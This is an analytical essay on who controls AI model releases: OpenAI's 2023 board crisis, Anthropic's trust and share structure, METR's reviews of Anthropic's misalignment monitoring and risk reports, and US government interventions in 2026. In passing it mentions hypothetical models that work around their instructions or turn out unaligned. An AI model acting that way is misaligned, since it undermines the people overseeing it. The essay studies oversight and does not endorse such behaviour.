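- On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman in a video call, removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before everyone else. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned.
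- On Saturday 18 November, investors pressed for Altman's return. A senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles.
- On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to the office to negotiate, and the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had said he favoured slowing AI down.
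- Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two newcomers joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

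### Who had the leverage

The directors kept their legal authority throughout. No shareholder could vote them out, and they could have refused to leave. They gave in because other people controlled almost everything the company needed.

The employees mattered most, since OpenAI was worth little without them. Many were about to sell shares to investors in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Testifying in 2026, Sutskever estimated that his stake was worth about $7 billion (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Joshua Achiam, a longtime researcher at the company, confirmed in his testimony that his was worth more than $10 million (American Bazaar, 2026). But money was probably not the employees' only reason for signing. They had heard no serious explanation for the dismissal, and most of their colleagues had signed.

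Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. It had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, much of it in computing power not yet delivered, and it already had a licence to the technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. If the employees had moved, they could have continued much the same work inside a company with no charitable mission. When executives warned the directors that OpenAI might collapse, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. That would have been a strong position if closing OpenAI had stopped the work, but Microsoft's offer meant the work would probably continue.

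Even the safety-minded directors seem to have accepted OpenAI's dependence on outside investment, which gave Microsoft this power. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyers played recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had believed it needed massive outside investment.

### Why the directors lost

In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called for government regulation. Their testimony strongly supports the incentives view because they had the right values, held the legal power and tried to use it.

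The directors also used their power badly. They gave staff and investors one vague sentence, changed interim chief executives within three days, and had no ally ready to explain the decision inside the company. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Toner has said that the directors had to act in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them. That may justify their silence before Friday's announcement, but it doesn't explain why they said so little over the next four days, when their evidence might have won over some of the staff.

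Murati's evidence was the most likely to do so. In 2026 she testified that Altman had created chaos, had told different people opposite things, and had at times been deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But in November 2023 she had been working to bring him back. If the board had first secured her support, it might have lasted longer, though it would still have faced the share sale and Microsoft's offer.

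Some people think Altman's dismissal had little to do with safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's testimony is fairly similar. Robertson and Lopatto report her saying that the dismissal resulted from a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single action, and that the pattern included problems with honesty and candour. She first learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her.

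But directors need accurate information to make decisions about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one instance reported in Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, he told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, she found approval for only one. In the example of the six-month delay, the directors might never hear about the fault if the chief executive chose not to tell them, and their views about later generations would then not affect the decision.

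Doubts about Altman's candour best explain why the directors acted, and their own mistakes help explain why they lost so quickly. Commercial leverage is the most likely reason they couldn't recover once those mistakes became obvious. The vote was also a poor measure of concern for the long-term future, because Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism but D'Angelo and Sutskever, who voted with them, were not part of the movement. Nobody was asking the board to stop a particular release, so the episode is direct evidence of whether directors can remove a chief executive, but only indirect evidence of whether they can refuse a deployment.

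### OpenAI's board since Altman's return

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Two months later, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team they had led. The company had promised that team a fifth of its computing power.

That year OpenAI's leaders also planned to end the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over the charity's assets. OpenAI spent much of 2025 negotiating with regulators and investors over how much control the nonprofit's board would keep (Fortune, 2026). In May it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general approved the final arrangement in October. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake in the business, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and appoints the business's directors.

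On paper, this left the board with considerable power over deployment. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require fixes or delays before OpenAI releases a model, according to Inside Philanthropy. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide matters of safety and security. The 2023 board had no such committee, and no outside official checked that the company listened to the board.

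The people are different, however. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remains on the board. Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company it supervises, so the two are not very independent of each other. The newer directors joined knowing that employees and investors had forced out the old board, and those employees and investors now have far more money at stake. The terms could also change. Fortune (2026) interviewed someone who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

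### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to avoid both OpenAI's old problem and the usual problem of investors choosing the board. They set up a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of shares that entitles it to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote.

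The first five trustees came largely from the network that wanted safety-minded people in power. They were Christiano, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the leaders of two global health charities, and the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and once worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, is still a trustee. His fellow trustees in October 2026 were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become an Anthropic executive.

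Stubbs said that, as a grandfather, he wanted to help AI serve humanity's long-term benefit, so the trustees may well care a lot about the long term. But none of the four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members may still be good at judging whether an executive is telling them the truth, which OpenAI's directors found hardest. Cuéllar's move is more worrying, because a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management.

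The directors the Trust has chosen have similar backgrounds. They are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Jay Kreps, a software executive who resigned in May 2026. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

Kreps's resignation exposed a weakness in the arrangement. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), explains that the Trust had still not filled his seat by early October and that the chief executive breaks ties on the board. For about five months, then, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, two of whom were the Amodeis. The trustees had the right to a majority but went without one because they didn't make an appointment. If the Trust's directors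 had all wanted to stop a release and the others had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter as chief executive.

### What the securities filing revealed

Anthropic had to describe its governance in detail before it went public in November 2026. Until then, outsiders knew little about the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, noted in October that the Trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

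Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the Trust can elect and remove most of the directors but cannot vote on other shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees can advise executives on a release, but to stop one they would have to rely on directors they had chosen or replace those directors.

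The seven founders gained more power. A company they jointly own holds a single new share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to decide the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. The founders decide by majority how to use that vote, so any four of them can control it. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they keep these votes even if they give away 98% of their shares, and lose them only after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, so their control will outlast most of their financial interest. That should make it easier for them to accept an alignment tax. But their control also means that nobody can easily correct them if they judge badly.

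In a serious dispute, Anthropic's founders would probably defeat the Trust. Under the earlier rules, a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, as Fortune reported in June. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can now overrule it together. At OpenAI, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have their own votes on certain matters, so in some circumstances they and the founders could defeat the Trust by voting.

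| | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust elects four, and the founders' share settles three |
| What directors must weigh on safety | The mission alone | Profits, the people affected and the mission |
| Who might change the arrangement | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |

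Anthropic's suppliers have less formal power than Microsoft had over OpenAI, because Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary votes. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all on computing, with about $71 billion due within a year. Zinner puts the proceeds of the share sale at about $117 billion. That would cover a year's bills and let the company afford a six-month delay, but it can't meet the whole commitment unless sales keep growing for years.

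### How Anthropic has used its control

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in 2022, when it kept a working version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Months later, in November, OpenAI released ChatGPT and won a market that Anthropic might have led. Toner praised Anthropic's restraint in a 2023 paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman complained about the paper and, by Toner's account, then tried to get her off the board, weeks before she and other directors dismissed him.

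Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports more recent examples from the filing. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and chose not to develop image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Limiting access cost some sales, but it also let selected organisations secure their software first, and Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public about two months later. Leaving out image generators may simply have been good business for a company that sells mostly to other companies. Anthropic also accepted a costly dispute with the Pentagon over the uses of Claude.

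Anthropic's written promises have become weaker. The first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, implied that it would pause training if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the company was then worth about $4 billion. It also cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic "to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

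In February 2026, when investors valued it at $380 billion, Anthropic adopted a looser policy that promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors carried on would not have helped anyone. By June Anthropic was arguably ahead, at least commercially, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed it ahead of OpenAI and xAI. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic would welcome a slower pace across the industry but would not slow down alone.

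Kaplan's argument is reasonable, and the race model in which closely matched teams add risk supports it. But Anthropic's leaders knew about competitors when they wrote the first policy. A promise to pause that lasts only until pausing would cost a great deal can't protect anyone in the situation it was written for. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, makes a similar point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She expects the real test of Anthropic's public purpose to come when pursuing it becomes costly.

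### What METR found

Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its claims about danger, which few companies with its commercial interests would volunteer to do. It claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

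Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. In a separate review in November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

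On 10 November, in an amended version of its October securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had published its own estimate five days earlier, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic would have made the statement unprompted.

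Anthropic gave METR enough access to criticise it. If METR is right about the August report, a director who relied on that report alone would have underestimated how fast the company's research was speeding up. The Trust's directors need someone like METR to check what the company tells them, just as Toner needed the safety board's records.

### Did founding Anthropic speed up the race?

The case that Anthropic helped to start the commercial race is strongest in 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, the rumours contributed to the race even while Anthropic was holding Claude back. Anthropic later became a leading developer and, according to Mowshowitz, raised $141 billion before its public share sale. He describes its current business plan as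 getting AI to improve AI, which the company says it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

Anthropic has fairly consistently replied that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does, so people who care about safety should be among those building it. It also argues that some of the most useful safety research requires the most advanced models, and that its "race to the top" improves what competitors do.

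The first part of this reply has become easier to believe, since Google, OpenAI, xAI and several Chinese companies would all be building advanced AI without Anthropic. Anthropic's founding therefore probably changed when dangerous systems arrive more than whether they do. But timing matters a great deal if safety research needs years. If Anthropic brought the most dangerous systems forward by six months, and research would have reduced the danger by 10% over a year, the lost half-year would leave the danger about 5% higher, so a 20% chance of catastrophe would become about 21%. Anthropic's research and example would have to lower the danger by at least that much to offset the increase. That seems achievable, but nobody has measured either effect. If research would have halved the danger every year, the same six months would raise 20% to about 28%, which would be much harder to offset.

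### What would have happened otherwise

No one can know how either company would have developed with different people in charge. If Altman had stayed out, OpenAI's employees might have moved to Microsoft and carried on with fewer restraints, or they might have been bluffing. Business Insider reported the next month that many had not wanted to work at Microsoft, and some might have stayed under Shear once the share sale was safe. If the Amodeis had stayed at OpenAI, they might have sided with Toner in 2023 and brought hundreds of researchers with them, or they might have lost their influence years earlier.

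The two cases aren't independent. Anthropic took senior staff from OpenAI, led Karnofsky to leave OpenAI's board, and gave researchers worried about safety another place to work. The employees who stayed at OpenAI were therefore less likely to side with a safety-minded board. Anthropic's success may have caused part of OpenAI's apparent failure, so counting them as one defeat and one victory for selection misjudges both.

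A rough calculation shows how much these two cases should change a reader's mind. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that safety-minded directors win 70% of open fights with management, or only 20%. The directors' defeat at OpenAI should raise her confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 73%. If she then counts Anthropic as a victory, it falls to about 43%. Her conclusion depends on how she counts Anthropic, and there isn't much evidence yet. Anthropic's founders kept control because nobody seriously challenged them, and there is no public record of the Trust's directors refusing a release that management wanted.

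Quiet successes would also be hard to see. If a committee at either company persuaded executives to fix a model before release, outsiders would probably hear only that the model had launched a few weeks late. Public crises are a biased sample of attempts to influence executives, because they happen when private persuasion has failed.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. OpenAI's case shows that legal control of a company isn't enough when its staff can take their work elsewhere, and Anthropic's early delay of Claude shows that safety-minded leaders will sometimes give up a commercial lead. Anyone designing a board could apply the first lesson without settling the larger argument. The directors would need their own source of information about safety, support among senior researchers before any dispute began, and contracts that kept the company's largest cloud partner from hiring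 its staff.

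## Whether governments take the decision away from companies

Even the best-designed board would matter less if a government official had the final say over a company's releases, and how much less would depend on the official's powers. Suppose a careful chief executive would withhold a dangerous model 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time, and an official with a veto would block half of the dangerous models that either tried to release. The careful executive's company would then release a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the careless executive's company 40%. The veto halves the danger, but the choice of chief executive still matters because a company can withhold a model without anyone's permission. That choice would stop mattering only if officials caught every dangerous model or could force a company to supply a system it wanted to withhold.

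In 2026 the US government kept some models off the market and punished a company for limiting how the military could use one.

### Four attempts to influence releases

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. The federal government, which had promised to leave AI companies alone, then intervened four times in six months.

| Step | Legal basis | Power to stop a release |
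|---|---|---|
| June 2: executive order on early access to models | The president's authority over federal agencies | None, since companies choose whether to take part |
| June 12: export-control letter to Anthropic | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | Took two models off the market until July 1, on disputed grounds |
| June 25: request to limit GPT-5.6 | None | None in law, but OpenAI complied for about two weeks |
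| September 29: accord with six companies | None | None |

Under the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as a licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked it.

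The classified tests measure only how well a model can hack. A model that sometimes worked around its instructions but was a mediocre hacker wouldn't count, so the chief executive in the six-month delay example might never have to show her system to anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes getting systems to act on human values, towards security against attack. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported they had not released it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

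### The order that withdrew two models

Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used a licence requirement to stop a release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department sent a letter barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

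Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the two legal grounds. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such letters to chip makers, but it had never before sent one that treated an AI model, rather than its weights or code, as the export.

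The doubtful step is calling a conversation with a model an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations control the "release" of technology, and that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The department itself said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. Its lawyers could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from finished software with enough effort, and the regulations don't treat giving that software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

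A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls within three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the option of reimposing the controls.

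The government can stop a public release, at least for a few weeks, by forbidding foreigners to use the model. This would work less well against a company that had checked its users' citizenship, because that company could keep selling to Americans. It also would not stop American staff from using the model inside the company, where it might already be helping to build its successor.

The case for this withdrawal was also weak, if Anthropic's account is right. A US company had warned officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic examined a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The department didn't consult other agencies before acting, and a senior official later told Congress that it didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026). In its statement, Anthropic still supports giving government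 the power to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process that Congress sets out in law.

### Requests and promises

Two White House offices obtained the next delay just by asking OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before a US launch. OpenAI first offered the model to about 20 companies while a Commerce Department testing centre examined it, then released it to the public on July 9. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

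When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". Commentators on both left and right disagreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its claim partly on the fact that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made much the same argument in June. The argument is a good one for that summer, because few companies would refuse a polite request two weeks after a competitor had lost its best products.

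The pressure was less obvious by September. Officials examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said they had asked for no changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that the examination wasn't an approval, because the government had no approval to give. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release in August because the company itself had classified the model as a critical hacking risk.

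Under the September accord, the companies commit to more, but officials gain no new power over them. The accord had no dates when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. On December 3 the White House announced that each company would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have its independent directors meet by then to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

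The accord could still affect a release through a company's own directors. At OpenAI in 2023, the board had to rely on what the chief executive told it. A committee with an auditor's report would be harder to mislead. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the report would affect a release only if the directors acted on it.

Companies therefore still make most of these decisions. In late November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve its protections, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No one had ordered the delay, so a different chief executive could have released the model.

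### When a company sets its own limits

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, officials wanted fewer restrictions on a model than the company did. Anthropic had sold Claude to the military but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

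Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out the second threat. The designation effectively barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. The Pentagon used two of them to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full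 appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling was still in force in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026).

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but Anthropic would lose a good deal of military business if even one designation is valid. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to other companies. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that can update, restrict or shut down a model after delivery has the same ability, and would need it if the model turned out to be unaligned.

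Anthropic's limits concerned what people might do with a model that followed their instructions, so the case doesn't show how the Pentagon would treat a company that withheld a model because the model was unsafe. It does show that a company's leaders can refuse the government and stay in business. Anthropic's shares were worth more than $1 trillion nine months later. A small developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. If the Pentagon had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic's values might not have decided the outcome.

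### Who the officials are

The president nominates the commerce secretary and the director of the NSA, who decides which AI models deserve the government's attention. The Senate votes on both nominations. White House advisers don't need the Senate's approval, and the president can dismiss almost any of these people at will. In April 2025, Trump removed the general who then ran the NSA after the activist Laura Loomer accused the general of disloyalty.

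The task force behind the December deadlines gives some idea of who gets such jobs. Its leaders know a lot about business, law and government, but none built a career on the risks of AI or the welfare of later generations. Stan names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. Clayton is a lawyer who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission. One vice chair, Emil Michael, was a senior executive at Uber and later argued the Pentagon's side against Anthropic. Another, Scott Kupor, was managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The third, Andrew Ferguson, is a lawyer whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

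Advisers can change a policy quickly. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the version he signed scaled-back, and the period for reviewing models had reportedly fallen from 90 days to 30. If the reports are right, a former adviser had more effect on the order than most officials who worked on it. This supports the idea that individuals matter in government, but it also suggests that a fellowship programme can expect little from placing junior staff, who are seldom present when a president changes his mind.

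Other companies can also influence officials, as the warning about Fable showed, and so can donors. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political committee supporting Trump. There is no evidence that the gift affected how officials treated OpenAI, whose model they delayed the following summer.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the industry's political money went to groups that try to influence who gets elected to Congress and state legislatures. These groups can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

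- Leading the Future, which opposes strict state laws on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans.
- Meta planned to spend about $65 million, mainly on state races.
- Public First, which two former members of Congress founded to support AI safeguards, set out to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The group's advertisements mostly attacked his earlier work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration enforcement. They taught voters little about AI, but they showed legislators considering similar bills, months before the election, that sponsoring one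 might make them targets too.

Neither side clearly won the spring primaries. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent more than $1 million each on two former members of Congress seeking to return. Melissa Bean won her Democratic primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First spent a similar amount on Valerie Foushee, a sitting member of Congress. She won by about one percentage point against Nida Allam, who had attacked her for accepting help funded by an AI company. The race was close enough that the spending may have decided it, but so could many other factors.

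The cryptocurrency industry had tried this approach in 2024, when it spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who wanted tight rules. Brown lost, though he might have lost anyway, because Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years. Politicians still took his defeat as a warning, and the next year Congress passed a law the industry wanted, with votes from both parties.

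None of the four federal steps in 2026 went through Congress, so this money had little direct effect on them. It will matter more if Congress considers a law giving officials real power to block releases. Supporters of such a law have less money than its opponents, and much of theirs comes from a company the law would regulate.

### Britain, Europe and China

British ministers have no general power to stop the release of an AI model. The country's AI Security Institute tests leading models with their developers' agreement, and Anthropic said the institute was among those that tested Fable's safeguards before launch. A company could ignore the institute's findings. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, it stressed crime, weapons and cyberattacks, but the institute also studies whether people could lose control of AI.

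The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, fine its developer, and in serious cases restrict the model or order it off the European market. The Next Web notes that these powers apply only once a model is on sale, so they can't prevent a first release. They also don't cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices. But the official code of practice for the most capable models lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess, so it addresses the problem of unaligned AI more directly than the American hacking tests do.

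But Europe's priorities may be changing. After Washington shut off Fable, some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and called for AI under European control, according to Sobhan. If a government wants its own leading model quickly, it has a new reason not to slow that model's development.

China comes closest to requiring permission in advance. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the authorities and pass a security assessment, which covers the model's answers on political topics. The rules don't apply to systems that a company keeps for internal use. The James Madison Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes the requirement as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. It fears that vetting by the White House could develop the same way. Chinese officials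 have published guidance that mentions losing control of AI, but it is hard to know how much weight they would give that risk against economic growth and competition with the United States.

### Would officials care more about the long-term future?

A government can restrain every company in the country at once, so an official who delays a model doesn't let a domestic rival take the market. She also usually doesn't own shares that would lose value. As long as her superiors support her, she gives up less by stopping than Grace's project leader does, so even a modest concern for later generations could affect her decision.

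Very little that officials did in 2026 suggests concern for the long-term future. They delayed Fable and GPT-5.6 over hacking, which could embarrass the government within weeks. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the memorandum requires systems to be reliable and controllable, but a military that wants the best models soon has the same reason to hurry as a company. It may even accept more risk. In the earlier model of when to deploy, a country that feared nuclear war accepted about nine times as much risk as someone trying to protect humanity's survival.

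Elections make this harder to change, because voters seldom reward prevention and a president with two years left has little to gain from reducing a danger that may be ten years away. But if AI could cause a disaster before the next election, even a politician who cares only about staying in office has a strong reason to prevent it, and public anxiety about AI adds to that reason. Short terms are most harmful where the damage builds slowly, for instance if people gradually hand over decisions to systems that they can't later remove.

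State involvement therefore probably makes decision-makers more careful about dangers that voters can already see, but does little for people who will live centuries from now. It also gives a few officials new ways to punish a company for being careful. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional right to overrule the president. Those limits would make the power harder to abuse. But an official would still have to decide when a model was dangerous enough to restrict, and under the present system the president would appoint that official and could fire them.

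## Whether long-term concern can be recognised beforehand and lasts in power

A president who wanted to give that job to someone who cared about later generations would first have to recognise such a person, and a board choosing a chief executive has the same problem. An ordinary career gives little evidence of whether someone cares about people who will live in 300 years, and every serious applicant can work out what the board hopes to hear.

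Suppose 1,000 people could do the job and 100 of them have deep long-term concern. 80% of those 100 pass an interview, but so do 30% of the other 900, because they have read the same books and learned what to say. Of the 350 who pass, 80 have the trait. The interview therefore raises the board's chance of picking someone with the trait from 10% to 23%, and the board will still choose wrongly about three times in four.

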